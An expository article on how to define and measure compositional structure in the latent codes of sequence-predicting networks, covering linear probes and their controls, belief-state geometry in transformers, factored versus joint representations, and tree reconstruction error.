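# Compositional structure in the latent codes of sequence-predicting neural networks, and how to measure it

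## What a compositional latent code would be

A sequence predictor is a neural network trained to output the next element of a sequence, or a whole output sequence, from what came before. Large language models are a familiar example, trained mostly to predict the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) from the tokens before it. Smaller sequence predictors reverse lists of letters or carry out simple commands. Each network turns its input into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and computes its output from them. A latent code is a vector or group of vectors that represents an input, a context or a task inside the network.

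Much of what these networks process is built from reusable parts. The word "dogs", for example, appears in many sentences and contributes roughly the same thing to each. A latent code could reflect this by using the same component for "dogs" wherever the word appears, or it could store a separate, unrelated vector for every sentence. Both codes can produce exactly the same outputs on a fixed set of sentences, so those outputs may not be enough to tell them apart.

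### Where the codes sit

A recurrent network processes its input one element at a time and updates a single vector, the hidden state, at each step. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Frege to ChatGPT* that this vector has to hold everything from the past that might matter later.

In some networks, an encoder turns the whole input into one vector, and a decoder produces the output from that vector alone. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained ten copies of such a network to reverse lists of letters, so that Q M Z became Z M Q. All ten reached 100% accuracy on lists that were not in the training data. The vector must therefore carry both the letters and their order, which makes it a convenient place to look for structure.

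Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have no such bottleneck. They keep a running vector, called the residual stream, at every token position, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Information passes between positions only through attention, which gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions. So a sentence has many candidate codes, one per position and layer, and the analyst has to choose among them. McCoy and colleagues chose the vector at the full stop for some of their analyses.

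A code can also represent a task. When a prompt contains a few worked examples, such as countries followed by their capitals, a language model will often continue the pattern. Some component of its hidden state must then distinguish "name the capital" from "translate into French". Researchers usually estimate this component, called the task vector, by averaging hidden states over many prompts for the same task.

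### The definition

The formal idea comes from the study of meaning in language, where the logician Richard Montague gave it its standard form. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, carried it over to neural networks. A code f is compositional if

f(x) = f(a) * f(b) whenever x consists of a and b.

Let x be the phrase "dogs jump", a the word "dogs" and b the word "jump". The function f is the network's map from inputs to vectors, so f(x) is the code for the phrase. The star is the composition function, a fixed rule for combining two vectors into one. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, the rule is addition, so if "dogs" has the vector [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" has [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" has [2.6, 1.5]. Combining the words and then encoding the phrase gives the same vector as encoding the words and then combining their vectors. Mathematicians call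 a map with this property a homomorphism. For longer inputs, the analyst supplies a tree that shows which parts combine with which, and the rule applies at every branch.

A single phrase always meets the condition, because any vector is the sum of two others. The condition restricts the code only when phrases share words, because each word must keep the same vector in every phrase. If "cats" has the vector [1.0, 0.5] and "sleep" has [−0.4, 0.9], addition fixes the codes of four phrases. The last column shows an alternative code that gives each phrase its own coordinate.

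| Phrase | Additive code | Lookup code |
|---|---|---|
| dogs jump | [2.6, 1.5] | [1, 0, 0, 0] |
| cats jump | [1.6, 2.3] | [0, 1, 0, 0] |
| dogs sleep | [1.6, 0.6] | [0, 0, 1, 0] |
| cats sleep | [0.6, 1.4] | [0, 0, 0, 1] |

In the additive code, swapping "cats" for "dogs" adds [1.0, −0.8] whatever the verb, so we can predict the code for the fourth phrase from the other three. In the lookup code, the same swap adds [1, −1, 0, 0] before "jump" and [0, 0, 1, −1] before "sleep", and the codes for three phrases give no information about the fourth.

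Without further restrictions, even the lookup code satisfies this definition. Andreas proves that if no two inputs have the same decomposition, some composition function always satisfies the equation exactly, because f(a) * f(b) can be defined as whatever vector the network gives x. Such a function can simply list the code for every input. An analyst can also treat each whole expression as one indivisible part, and Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) note in *Compositionality decomposed* that this trivial solution does not formally violate the principle of compositionality. Calling a code compositional is therefore informative only if the analyst has named the parts and restricted the composition function to something simple, preferably before looking at the codes.

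Even then, the equation is an idealization. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) points out that in a transformer, the vector for "car" inside a caption depends on the rest of the caption, so there is no single f("car") to put in the equation. In practice, analysts estimate the part vectors that fit best across many inputs and report how far the real codes are from satisfying the equation.

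### Five claims under one word

Hupkes and colleagues trace part of the long disagreement over whether neural networks are compositional to the word itself, which different researchers interpret differently. At least five claims go by the name:

1. Decodability: a reader trained on the codes can recover the parts from them.
2. Composition: the code for a whole is a fixed, simple function of vectors for its parts.
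3. Position: the code records which part is in which place, so that "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" receive different codes.
4. Use: the network's own output depends on that structure.
5. Generalization: the network behaves correctly on new combinations of familiar parts.

Each needs its own test, because evidence for one may not be evidence for the others. In the lookup code, a reader that adds the first and third coordinates gets 1 for every phrase about dogs and 0 for every phrase about cats, so it decodes the animal perfectly even though the code is a list of unrelated entries. Conversely, a code that sends every input to zero satisfies the additive equation exactly, with zero vectors for all the parts, but a reader can recover nothing about the input from it. Andreas observed something similar in an image-classifying network, whose codes fitted an additive model well at the very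 start of training, when they barely distinguished one input from another.

Position has to be encoded separately because addition gives the same result in any order. The vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" have the same sum whichever animal does the chasing, and 4 − 7 would get the same code as 7 − 4. A network could avoid this by using unrelated vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object, but it would then need an independent vector for every pairing of a word with a position, which McCoy and colleagues consider unlikely in a large language model. They instead test the tensor product representation, which multiplies each part's vector with a vector for its position before summing.

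Showing that a network uses a property takes different evidence from showing that its code contains the property. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) recounts, in its review of earlier work, that codes can contain properties the network's task does not require. A reader will recover an unused property as easily as a used one, so testing for use requires intervening on the code. In amnesic probing, for example, researchers remove the information about a property from the code and measure whether the network's behaviour changes.

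Generalization, the last of the five, is the only one that concerns behaviour alone. Russin and colleagues retell a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans about a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker has learned the twenty word meanings and a rule for joining them, while another has memorized the meaning of each sentence separately. They behave identically on those hundred sentences. Evans proposed examining the speakers' internal states or, failing that, introducing a new name in one sentence and seeing who can understand it in the others. Both tests can be used on neural networks, but their results can differ. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might form compositional codes only for the combinations in its training data, and fail on the rest.

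### Tools for reading a code

Decodability tests usually use a linear probe. An analyst collects codes, labels each with the property of interest (1 for "dogs", 0 for "cats") and fits the probe by linear regression. The probe multiplies each coordinate of a code by a weight, then adds the products and a constant. The regression chooses the weights and constant that bring these totals closest to the labels, without changing the network. The analyst then scores the probe on codes that weren't used to fit it.

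The usual score for a probe of a continuous property is explained variance, written R². It equals one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, a useless one scores about 0, and a bad one can score below 0 on fresh data. R² can also test composition by measuring how well the vectors of the parts predict the whole code.

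Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, divided by the product of the two lengths. For "dogs" and "jump" above, that gives 0.66 divided by 3.84, or about 0.17. The scale runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for identical ones. What counts as high depends on the setting. Two random directions in a thousand dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, but codes that share a large common component have a high cosine whatever they stand for. This is a reason to subtract the average code first.

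Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of codes varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Jeffrey Elman used it in 1991 to follow the hidden states of a simple recurrent network as the network processed a sentence word by word. The number of components needed to describe a set of codes is a clue to their structure. An additive code for Evans's hundred sentences varies along at most 18 directions, nine for the names and nine for the predicates, while a lookup code for them varies along 99.

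These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison. A linear probe can fit any labels to the lookup code, even random ones. Flexible probes are worse, and *Excess Separability* (2026) reports the standard warning that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property computable from the input. John Hewitt and Percy Liang therefore introduced control tasks in 2019. They gave each word a random label, trained the same kind of probe on those labels, and compared the result with the probe's score on the real property. A probe that does well on both is memorizing. A linear probe that fails to recover a property shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point in the network.

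The other comparison is with an untrained copy of the network. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) makes this comparison for a network that builds molecules. Linear probes on the trained network's codes recovered chemical properties such as drug-likeness with a score of 0.586, while an identical network with random weights scored 0.581 on the same 32,054 molecules. No property differed by more than 0.036, and the untrained copy did slightly better on molecular size and weight. Training did have an effect, since only the trained network could generate good molecules, but these probes did not detect it. The properties were already decodable from the way the input entered the network.

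### The dispute over symbols

People argued about compositional codes long before they could measure them. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Fodor and the psychologist Pylyshyn argued against the idea that neural networks could explain human thought. Their central argument starts from what they called systematicity, the observation that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorized a phrase book might understand only one of the two, because any page of a phrase book can be learned without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by proposing that the mental representations of the two thoughts contain the same parts, and networks as they understood them had no parts to share. They wrote in a footnote that adding a unit for "John-agent" would not help, because if that feature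 is atomic, it is no more related to "John-patient" than to "has-a-handle".

Russin and colleagues present Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument as a dilemma. Either networks lack compositional structure and should fail wherever behaviour depends on it, or they succeed by implementing a symbol system and add nothing new to psychology. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted the second possibility, writing that they had "no objection at all to networks as potential implementation models". The first half of the argument has drawn strong objections. David Chalmers observed that it rests on features common to all networks, so it would prove that even networks built to implement a symbol system are unsystematic. Robert Hadley added that one can program a symbolic system to be unsystematic.

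Eliminativists draw the opposite conclusion, that if networks without built-in symbols can do what minds do, theories of the mind can drop symbols or keep them as a rough description. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) partly agree in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* They argue that modern networks show the abilities that once seemed to require symbols, which undermines the old inference from behaviour to symbols in the head. For example, about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared. But they keep symbolic systems as a description of the problems that minds and networks have to solve, and they expect the internal mechanism to fall somewhere between implementing symbols and doing without them. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), however, maintains that networks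 still lack human-like systematic compositionality.

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) took an intermediate position, comparing symbolic theories of thought to Newtonian mechanics, which is indispensable for explanation but, according to quantum theory, never exactly true. On this view, later called limitivism, a network approaches a symbol system as certain quantities approach a limit, such as when the number of units grows without bound or the overlap between stored vectors shrinks to zero. Real networks do not reach the limit, so symbolic descriptions of them hold approximately.

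This brings the dispute closer to a question of measurement. If a network implements a symbol system exactly, the right compositional model should fit its codes with no error that affects its behaviour, but if symbols are a convenient fiction, no such model should fit much better than chance. McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism on these grounds. When they edited the codes of GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as though they were swapping symbols, the output changed as predicted with an average accuracy of 0.903. That is high, but a true symbol system would score 1. An implementationalist can reply that the score fell short because the analysts had the parts slightly wrong.

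Another of their results is harder to explain away. They trained a separate network to reconstruct sentences from GPT-OSS's codes at the full stop. Although it was trained only on real codes, its accuracy was 0.71 on real codes from the middle layer and 0.96 on idealized codes, which a compositional model had assembled from words and positions. The idealized codes had an advantage, because the model that built them was given the correct words and positions, while the real codes may have lost some of that information. Still, the network could hardly have done so well on the idealized codes unless the real ones contained much the same structure in a noisier form.

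## Testing on data whose hidden parts are known

Nobody has a complete list of the parts of English, so it is hard to tell whether an analyst has chosen the right parts for GPT-OSS. Artificial data avoid this problem because the experimenter designs the hidden processes that generate the sequences. Before training a network, the experimenter can calculate what an ideal predictor would have to keep track of and write down what the code should look like. If the network's code differs from that prediction, a poor guess about the parts can't be the reason.

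### What an ideal predictor tracks

The usual generator is a hidden Markov model, a machine with a few internal states and a vocabulary of tokens. At each step it emits a token and either moves to a new state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but never the states. Each token x has a matrix T(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the machine, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j.

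*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a machine that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point in the cycle has to give each of the three states a probability of 1/3. If the first two tokens they read are 0 then 1, the random bit must come next. If they are 1 then 0, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

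The observer's probabilities for the states form the predictive vector, also called the belief state. When a new token x arrives, the old vector η becomes

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**),

where η is a row of probabilities and **1** is a column of ones. The numerator weighs every state by how likely it was and how readily it would have produced x. The denominator is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, applied once per token.

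The predictive vector contains everything about the past that helps to predict the future, which can be more than is needed to predict the next token. For example, after either 01 or 10, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the token after that is certain to be 0 if the context was 01, and is 1 with probability 3/4 if it was 10. A network that stored only its next-token prediction could use the same vector for both contexts, while one that tracked the belief state would need two different vectors.

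A belief state over three hidden states consists of three probabilities that sum to one. Only two of them are free, so we can draw each belief as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. With d states, the beliefs lie in d − 1 dimensions.

### Belief states in transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such sequences and looked for this shape in the residual stream. One of their generators, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, and its belief states form a fractal inside the triangle. They fitted a linear regression from the 64 coordinates of the final residual stream to the correct beliefs, and its output reproduced the fractal in some detail.

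A regression with 64 inputs might produce an attractive picture from almost any data, so they checked the result. A regression fitted on 20% of the examples still reproduced the pattern on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs, so that each example had another example's belief as its target, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle. The fit also improved steadily during training, as did the network's predictions.

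Their other generator emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's codes followed distances between belief states closely (R² of 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions much less closely (0.31). The belief states appeared only when the researchers joined the vectors from all the layers, so probing the last layer alone would have missed them.

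These generators had at most five states and three tokens. The experiments showed that beliefs were decodable but didn't test whether the network used them. They also provided no evidence about composition, because each sequence came from a single process.

### Two predictions for a world with parts

Suppose two hidden machines run side by side, each with two states. At every step each machine emits a 0 or a 1, and a fixed table turns the pair into one token: 00 becomes A, 01 becomes B, 10 becomes C and 11 becomes D. The network receives only the tokens. Each machine is a factor, one of several hidden processes that jointly generate the sequence.

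Suppose the letters so far imply beliefs of (0.8, 0.2) about the first factor and (0.3, 0.7) about the second. A factored representation stores each belief in its own subspace, with the subspaces at right angles. A joint representation has one entry for every combination of states. If the factors are independent, each entry is the product of one probability from each belief, such as 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the whole vector is (0.24, 0.56, 0.06, 0.14).

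The factored code and the joint code both meet the definition of a compositional code. The factored code adds the vectors of its parts, and the joint code multiplies them. A linear probe can't tell the two apart, because it can add the first two joint entries to get back 0.8. But they vary in different numbers of dimensions. The factored code needs one free number per factor, so it varies in two dimensions. The joint code has four entries that sum to one, so it varies in three.

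For factors with d₁, d₂, …, d_N dimensions, the two predictions are:

- joint: (d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N) − 1
- factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

With ten factors of three states each, that means 59,048 dimensions against 20.

The factored code is smaller because it leaves out correlations between the factors. In the table, the second column shows the belief above, and the third shows a belief in which the factors are correlated.

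| States of the two factors | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| first in 1, second in 1 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| first in 1, second in 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| first in 2, second in 1 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| first in 2, second in 2 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The separate beliefs about each factor are the same in both columns, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), so the factored code is the same too. It loses about 0.12 bits of information about how the factors are related. Suppose a later token reveals that the first factor was in state 2. Under the correlated belief, the second factor must also have been in state 2, but a network with only the factored code would give that a probability of 0.7.

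*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) proves that the smaller factored code loses nothing if the beliefs start out independent and, for each token, the matrix T(x) is a product of separate matrices, one per factor. The update rule then applies to each factor's belief separately, so the beliefs stay independent. One factor can still influence another, but only through symbols that the token reveals.

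### Five factors behind 433 tokens

Shai and colleagues tested the two predictions with five factors. Three were Mess3 processes, which each emit one of three symbols, and two were Bloch Walks, which each emit one of four. No finite-state hidden Markov model can generate a Bloch Walk, but a predictive vector of three numbers, one of them fixed, is enough to predict it. The five symbols make 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations, each with its own token, and a start-of-sequence marker brings the vocabulary to 433. Under the paper's numbering, token 347 stands for the symbols 2, 1, 2, 0 and 3. The network receives the tokens only as distinct items, with no indication of which symbols each one stands for.

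Each of the five factors has a three-dimensional predictive vector, so the joint code would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored code in 5 × 2 = 10. The main network was a transformer with four layers and a residual stream of width 120, trained to predict the next token in eight-token sequences.

Linear regression recovered all five beliefs from the trained network, as expected under either hypothesis. The hypotheses differ in how many principal components are needed to account for 95% of the variance in the residual stream. The factored code would need 10. The joint code would need 135, which is fewer than its total number of dimensions because some of them vary very little. The network needed about 100 components before training and settled at 11.

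Networks with a width of 480, twice what the joint code needs, also produced the factored form. This matters because a width of 120 is too small to hold the full joint code, so the result at that width alone might only reflect a lack of room. Longer sequences of 33 and 101 tokens made little difference.

A small number of dimensions doesn't show that each factor has its own subspace. For that, the researchers used what they call a vary-one analysis:

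1. Choose one factor, and fix the symbol sequences of the other four.
2. Run the network on many sequences in which only the chosen factor's symbols change.
3. Subtract the average code, which removes the contribution of the fixed factors.
4. Repeat with other fixed sequences, pool the results, and find the principal components of what remains.

The leading components give a candidate subspace for that factor. In the trained network, the five subspaces had 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they shared few directions. Two of the factors each took up four dimensions instead of the predicted two, which would account for the total of 14.

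Subspaces can share no direction and still be far from perpendicular, like two lines that cross at 30 degrees. The researchers therefore also measured overlap, the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. During training, the overlap fell sharply for all ten pairs of factors, but only in the first two components of each. Each factor's belief needs two dimensions, and the later components carried little of the variance.

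The factoring began in the embedding, the table of vectors that the network assigns to tokens before any layer processes them. After training, the embeddings varied along about 12 directions, the number needed to represent the symbols, since a set of three symbols takes two directions and a set of four takes three. Successive pairs of directions sorted the tokens by their symbols for different factors. So the network had learned which tokens share a symbol, presumably because those tokens have the same effect on one of the five beliefs.

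This is strong evidence for an additive code, but it is less clear what the code represents. Shai and colleagues point out that in these processes each factor's belief corresponds one-to-one with the prediction for its next symbol, so the experiment can't distinguish a network that tracks five hidden processes from one that stores five next-symbol predictions. The output layer might also encourage an additive code. It computes a score for every token as a linear function of the final code, and these scores act as log probabilities. When a token's symbols are independent, its probability is a product, so its log probability is a sum with one term per factor. Factors like the two-random-bits process, where different beliefs often give the same next-symbol prediction, would make a harder test.

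### Factors that depend on each other

In a second experiment, Shai and colleagues linked the factors in a chain, so that the symbol from one selected the parameters of the next. The factors then influence each other, but the mathematical condition for factoring still holds. The trained network again used 10 dimensions. The vary-one analysis doesn't work here, because changing one factor also changes those further down the chain. In such cases, the method is to find the subspaces from the directions a regression uses to predict each belief.

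They then broke the condition by adding a noisy channel that replaced each token, with probability ε, with a random one before the network saw it. This correlates the beliefs about the factors because each token is informative about either all of them or none, depending on whether it was replaced.

For example, suppose two factors have symbols that reveal their states exactly, all four combinations of states start equally likely, and ε is 0.2. A token indicating that both factors are in state 1 raises the probability of that combination to 0.85 and lowers each of the other three to 0.05. Each factor on its own is then in state 1 with probability 0.9. A factored code would imply that neither is in state 1 with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but the true probability is 0.05.

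Shai and colleagues tried values of ε from 0 to 0.5. In every case, the network's code first collapsed to about ten dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. With ε at 0.05 or less, it stayed close to the factored form. With more noise, it slowly expanded into more dimensions and the network's predictions improved. They conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning that training favours factored solutions even when others predict better.

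The networks clearly learn the individual factors before the correlations between them, but there may be a simpler reason for this order. Most of the predictable structure in these sequences comes from the factors, and the correlations add refinements, so a network that learned whatever reduced its error fastest would also learn the factors first. If that is the reason, an analyst could still expect factored codes wherever the correlations are weak, but would have less reason to expect them in fully trained networks whose data contain strong correlations.

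### Recurrent networks and other training tasks

Shai and colleagues repeated the five-factor experiment with two kinds of recurrent network. A plain recurrent network of width 32 matched the transformers, with 10 components covering about 95% of the variance, but at width 64 it took about 16. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, needed a similar number at width 32. Regression still recovered all five factors every time, and a recurrent network of width 256, which had room for the joint code, stayed much closer to the factored code.

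*Predictive learning enables compositional representations* (2025) trained a recurrent network only to predict the next frames of a video with several independent hidden variables, each changing according to its own dynamics. The network formed separate clusters of units, each implementing one kind of dynamics. Competition between the clusters selected the right one from the input, without a label. The network also predicted correctly for combinations of dynamics missing from its training. The reusable parts in this network are groups of units that perform a computation, whereas the factors in the transformer experiments are directions in a shared vector.

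Prediction doesn't always have this effect, and whether it does depends partly on how far ahead the network must predict. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, used a row of S positions and moves of up to A steps in either direction. The network received a position and a move, and had to output the resulting position. Every position had its own input coordinate, so the input didn't show which positions were adjacent. The network could solve the task by memorizing the result for every pair of position and move, or by representing positions in order along a line and adding the move.

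Networks trained on short moves solved the task without arranging the positions in order. When the moves were long enough, the codes in the last hidden layer collapsed onto a line. The required move length grew in proportion to the number of positions, and the collapse also required a deep network. Ratzon and Barak explain this by the known tendency of deep linear networks towards low-dimensional solutions. Longer moves add many more pairs to memorize, all of which fit one simple rule, so a low-dimensional solution becomes easier to find. For a ring of 100 positions, their formula puts the effective dimension of the best linear predictor at about 32 when moves span one step and about 4 when they span ten.

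A network trained on two separate environments also aligned its codes for matching positions when the moves were long, but not when they were short. So whether two tasks share a code can depend on the training objective as well as on how similar the tasks are. But the horizon in these experiments is the length of a single move, which has no obvious counterpart in text.

Training on many tasks at once can also force a code to separate its variables. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, considered a network that receives noisy measurements of a hidden point in D dimensions and must decide which side of each of several boundaries the point lies on. An ideal network gives a probability for each answer. The closer this probability is to one half, the closer the estimated point is to the boundary. The distances to at least D boundaries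 that face in different directions are enough to calculate where the point is.

So any network that answers optimally must contain an estimate of the hidden point, and the proof shows that a linear probe can recover it if the output units have the usual S-shaped response. With many more tasks than dimensions, the separate coordinates are also represented at right angles to each other. The argument requires noise, because without it every answer would be certain and would carry no information about distance.

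In experiments with D = 2, the researchers fitted a probe on three quadrants of the space and tested it on the fourth. It scored an r² of 0.96, against 0.97 when they fitted it on all four. The recurrent networks had seen every quadrant during training, so this result shows that the code has the same layout throughout the space, but not how the networks handle new combinations. GPT-2-style transformers needed fewer tasks than the recurrent networks to arrange the coordinates at right angles.

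### Why prediction need not produce a belief state

A network can predict the next token perfectly without having a belief state in the vector from which it predicts. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a language that has two sentences, ACA and BCB. The second token is always C, so a perfect predictor can use the same final vector after A and after B. The difference matters one step later, when a transformer, unlike a plain recurrent network, can look back at the first token through attention.

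Predicting several future tokens at once doesn't solve this problem. In their second example, the sentences are DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, where the two letters after D are the same and the two after S differ. After either D or S, each of the next two letters is equally likely to be A or B. A network that predicts each position separately can therefore treat D and S alike, even though they determine whether the two letters match.

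Hu and colleagues also describe a training objective that does guarantee a belief state. One encoder reads the beginning of a sequence forwards, another reads the end backwards, and each produces a vector. From the two vectors together, the network predicts the token after the beginning and the token before the end. If it does this perfectly, the forward vector is enough to reconstruct the whole future, starting with the last token, then the one before it given the last, and so on back to the present. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues prove a similar guarantee in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) for a network that learns to predict its own next hidden state as well as the next token.

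The negative results concern what a network could do. Training may still lead to belief states, as it did in Shai and colleagues' 2024 experiments, but in their network trained on the two-random-bits process, the belief states were spread across the layers. So finding no predictive vector at one point in a transformer doesn't show that the network has lost track of the hidden state.

The codes also don't always keep getting closer to the ideal beliefs as training continues. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, and the error of a linear probe for the beliefs fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. In one network trained for 100 million steps, the error later rose again and then began to level off. A transformer of finite size can't compute the exact beliefs, so Farrugia-Roberts suggests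 that the codes pass close to them on the way to something the network can represent.

### Controls for a belief probe

Even when the correct beliefs are known, a probe can score well without showing that the network learned them. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on hidden Markov models with four states and six tokens, and varied how much each token revealed about the state. Linear probes recovered the exact beliefs with an R² of 0.925 when tokens were very informative, 0.849 when they were moderately informative and 0.777 when they revealed little. But probes on untrained transformers recovered the beliefs about equally well, and a probe that received only the last four tokens did better than either.

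When recent tokens nearly determine the belief, a probe can succeed even on an untrained network, because a random network passes recent tokens along and the probe can compute the belief from them. It is better to choose a process in which old tokens matter, and to report how well the probe does on an untrained network and on a short history of tokens. This objection applies less to the dimension count in the five-factor experiment, because the untrained network needed about 100 components and the trained one needed 11.

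Abdullah X also sorted the codes into four clusters and swapped codes between sequences. Replacing a code with one from a different cluster changed the network's output more than replacing it with one from the same cluster. The difference was large with informative tokens and about a hundred times smaller with uninformative ones. This shows that the output depends on something the clusters capture, though four clusters can represent a belief only coarsely.

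As another control, an experimenter can train the same architecture on the original data and on two shuffled versions of it. Shuffling the tokens within each sequence destroys their order but keeps the sequence's mix of tokens, and shuffling them across the whole corpus destroys both. If a probe scores almost as well after shuffling, it was mostly detecting which tokens occur.

In 2026, one experimenter used these controls in seven small domains, from Bach chorales to flight records, to test the idea that a network's code contains a feature only if predicting the next token requires it. For two of the domains, the experimenter published predictions before training that the code would lack a certain feature, with 0.10 as the limit on the probe's margin. Both predictions were wrong. A network needs only the current cell and the goal to continue a path through a maze, yet a probe recovered the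 starting cell with an accuracy 0.15 above that for an untrained network. In web-server logs, a probe recovered a running count of large responses by a margin of 0.22, even after allowing for position in the sequence.

The shuffled web logs were about as easy to predict as the originals, so the logs had little order for this control to remove. The comparison with untrained networks still counts against the idea, because both trained networks kept information they didn't strictly need.

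### Towards natural text

All of the five-factor results come from small networks in synthetic worlds, where the factors generate everything the network sees. In natural text, many hidden variables act at once, and nobody knows their true values. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) adds a known one. While a language model wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea pushed its residual stream in one of eight directions. A hidden Markov chain arranged as a ring set the direction, which changed to a neighbouring one every 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone.

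A linear probe recovered the ideal belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. Its best guess was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the chain and had access to the model that wrote the text. On the same test, the R² was 0.41 for a control network whose training text used the same eight directions but jumped between them at random, so there was no ring to learn. Most of the probe's success therefore came from recognizing the current direction, and only the remaining 0.08 could reflect what the network had learned about how the directions follow one another.

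Jerpelea also averaged the codes for each direction, and the eight averages formed a ring in the right order. This alone was not good evidence that the network had learned the ring, because codes just after a change still contain traces of the previous direction. The previous direction is always a neighbour, so these traces alone would bring neighbouring averages closer together. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first change, the ring disappeared from the leading components. A more specific test still found it in a less prominent plane, where the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, so the network seems to have learned the ring.

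With an existing language model, the analyst must search for hidden variables without knowing what they are. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each code as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Levinson grouped features that point into the same small subspace, then looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a similar shape, as beliefs about three or four states would. On a small transformer trained on a five-factor process with 432 tokens, the method found all five factors without being given them in advance, with a mean R² of 0.61.

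The search found 13 candidates in Gemma. A triangle can also arise when separate features each cover one region of it, without any of them representing a mixture. To rule this out, Levinson tested whether a code's position within the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five candidates passed on at least one set of examples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. Only one of the five also had a positive result when Levinson pushed the code towards a corner and checked whether the text changed to match. Its corners seemed to stand for first, second and third person, although the second-person corner was hard to identify even in unaltered text. Its steering score was 0.419, while one random group reached 0.358.

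## Measuring how well codes can be rebuilt from parts

In the five-factor experiment, the evidence for an additive code was the number of dimensions the code took up. When analysts know the parts of every input, they can test for a compositional code more directly by building one, fitting it as closely as possible to the network's codes, and measuring the remaining difference. Andreas turned this idea into a general procedure called tree reconstruction error (TRE). It needs only a list of codes and a label for each input, so it works for any kind of network.

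### The procedure

1. Label every input x with a tree d that shows its parts and how they combine. A blue circle gets the label ⟨blue, circle⟩, and larger trees join smaller ones.
2. Choose a distance δ between codes, such as the ordinary distance or one minus the cosine similarity.
3. Choose a composition function *, such as addition.
4. Give every part p its own vector η(p), and adjust these vectors until the codes built from them are as close as possible to the real ones.
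5. Report the average distance that remains.

In symbols, the rebuilt code f̂ follows two rules:

- f̂(p) = η(p) for a single part p
- f̂(⟨d, d′⟩) = f̂(d) * f̂(d′) for a combination

The best part vectors are the ones that minimize the sum of δ(f(x), f̂(d)) over all inputs. With those vectors in place, the errors for one input and for a set of n inputs are:

- TRE(x) = δ(f(x), f̂(d))
- TRE = (1/n) Σ TRE(x)

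With addition and squared distance, step 4 is an ordinary linear regression with one 0-or-1 column per part. For other smooth choices, gradient descent can find the vectors.

The part vectors don't have to be codes that the network produces, since many networks never receive "blue" without a shape. The error includes any dependence on context.

Andreas proves that a code satisfies the definition of compositionality exactly when its TRE is zero for every input. Real codes rarely reach zero, so the difficulty in practice is deciding how small the error should be for a code to count as compositional.

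### A worked example

Suppose a network gives these codes to four coloured shapes:

| | circle | square |
|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| blue | (3, 0) | (3, 3) |

The first coordinate depends only on colour, so an additive model fits it exactly. The second rises by 2 from circle to square when the shape is red and by 3 when it is blue, so no single vector for "square" fits both colours. A least-squares fit gives red = (1, −0.25), blue = (3, 0.25), circle = (0, 0) and square = (0, 2.5). The rebuilt codes are then (1, −0.25), (1, 2.25), (3, 0.25) and (3, 2.75), and each is 0.25 away from the real code.

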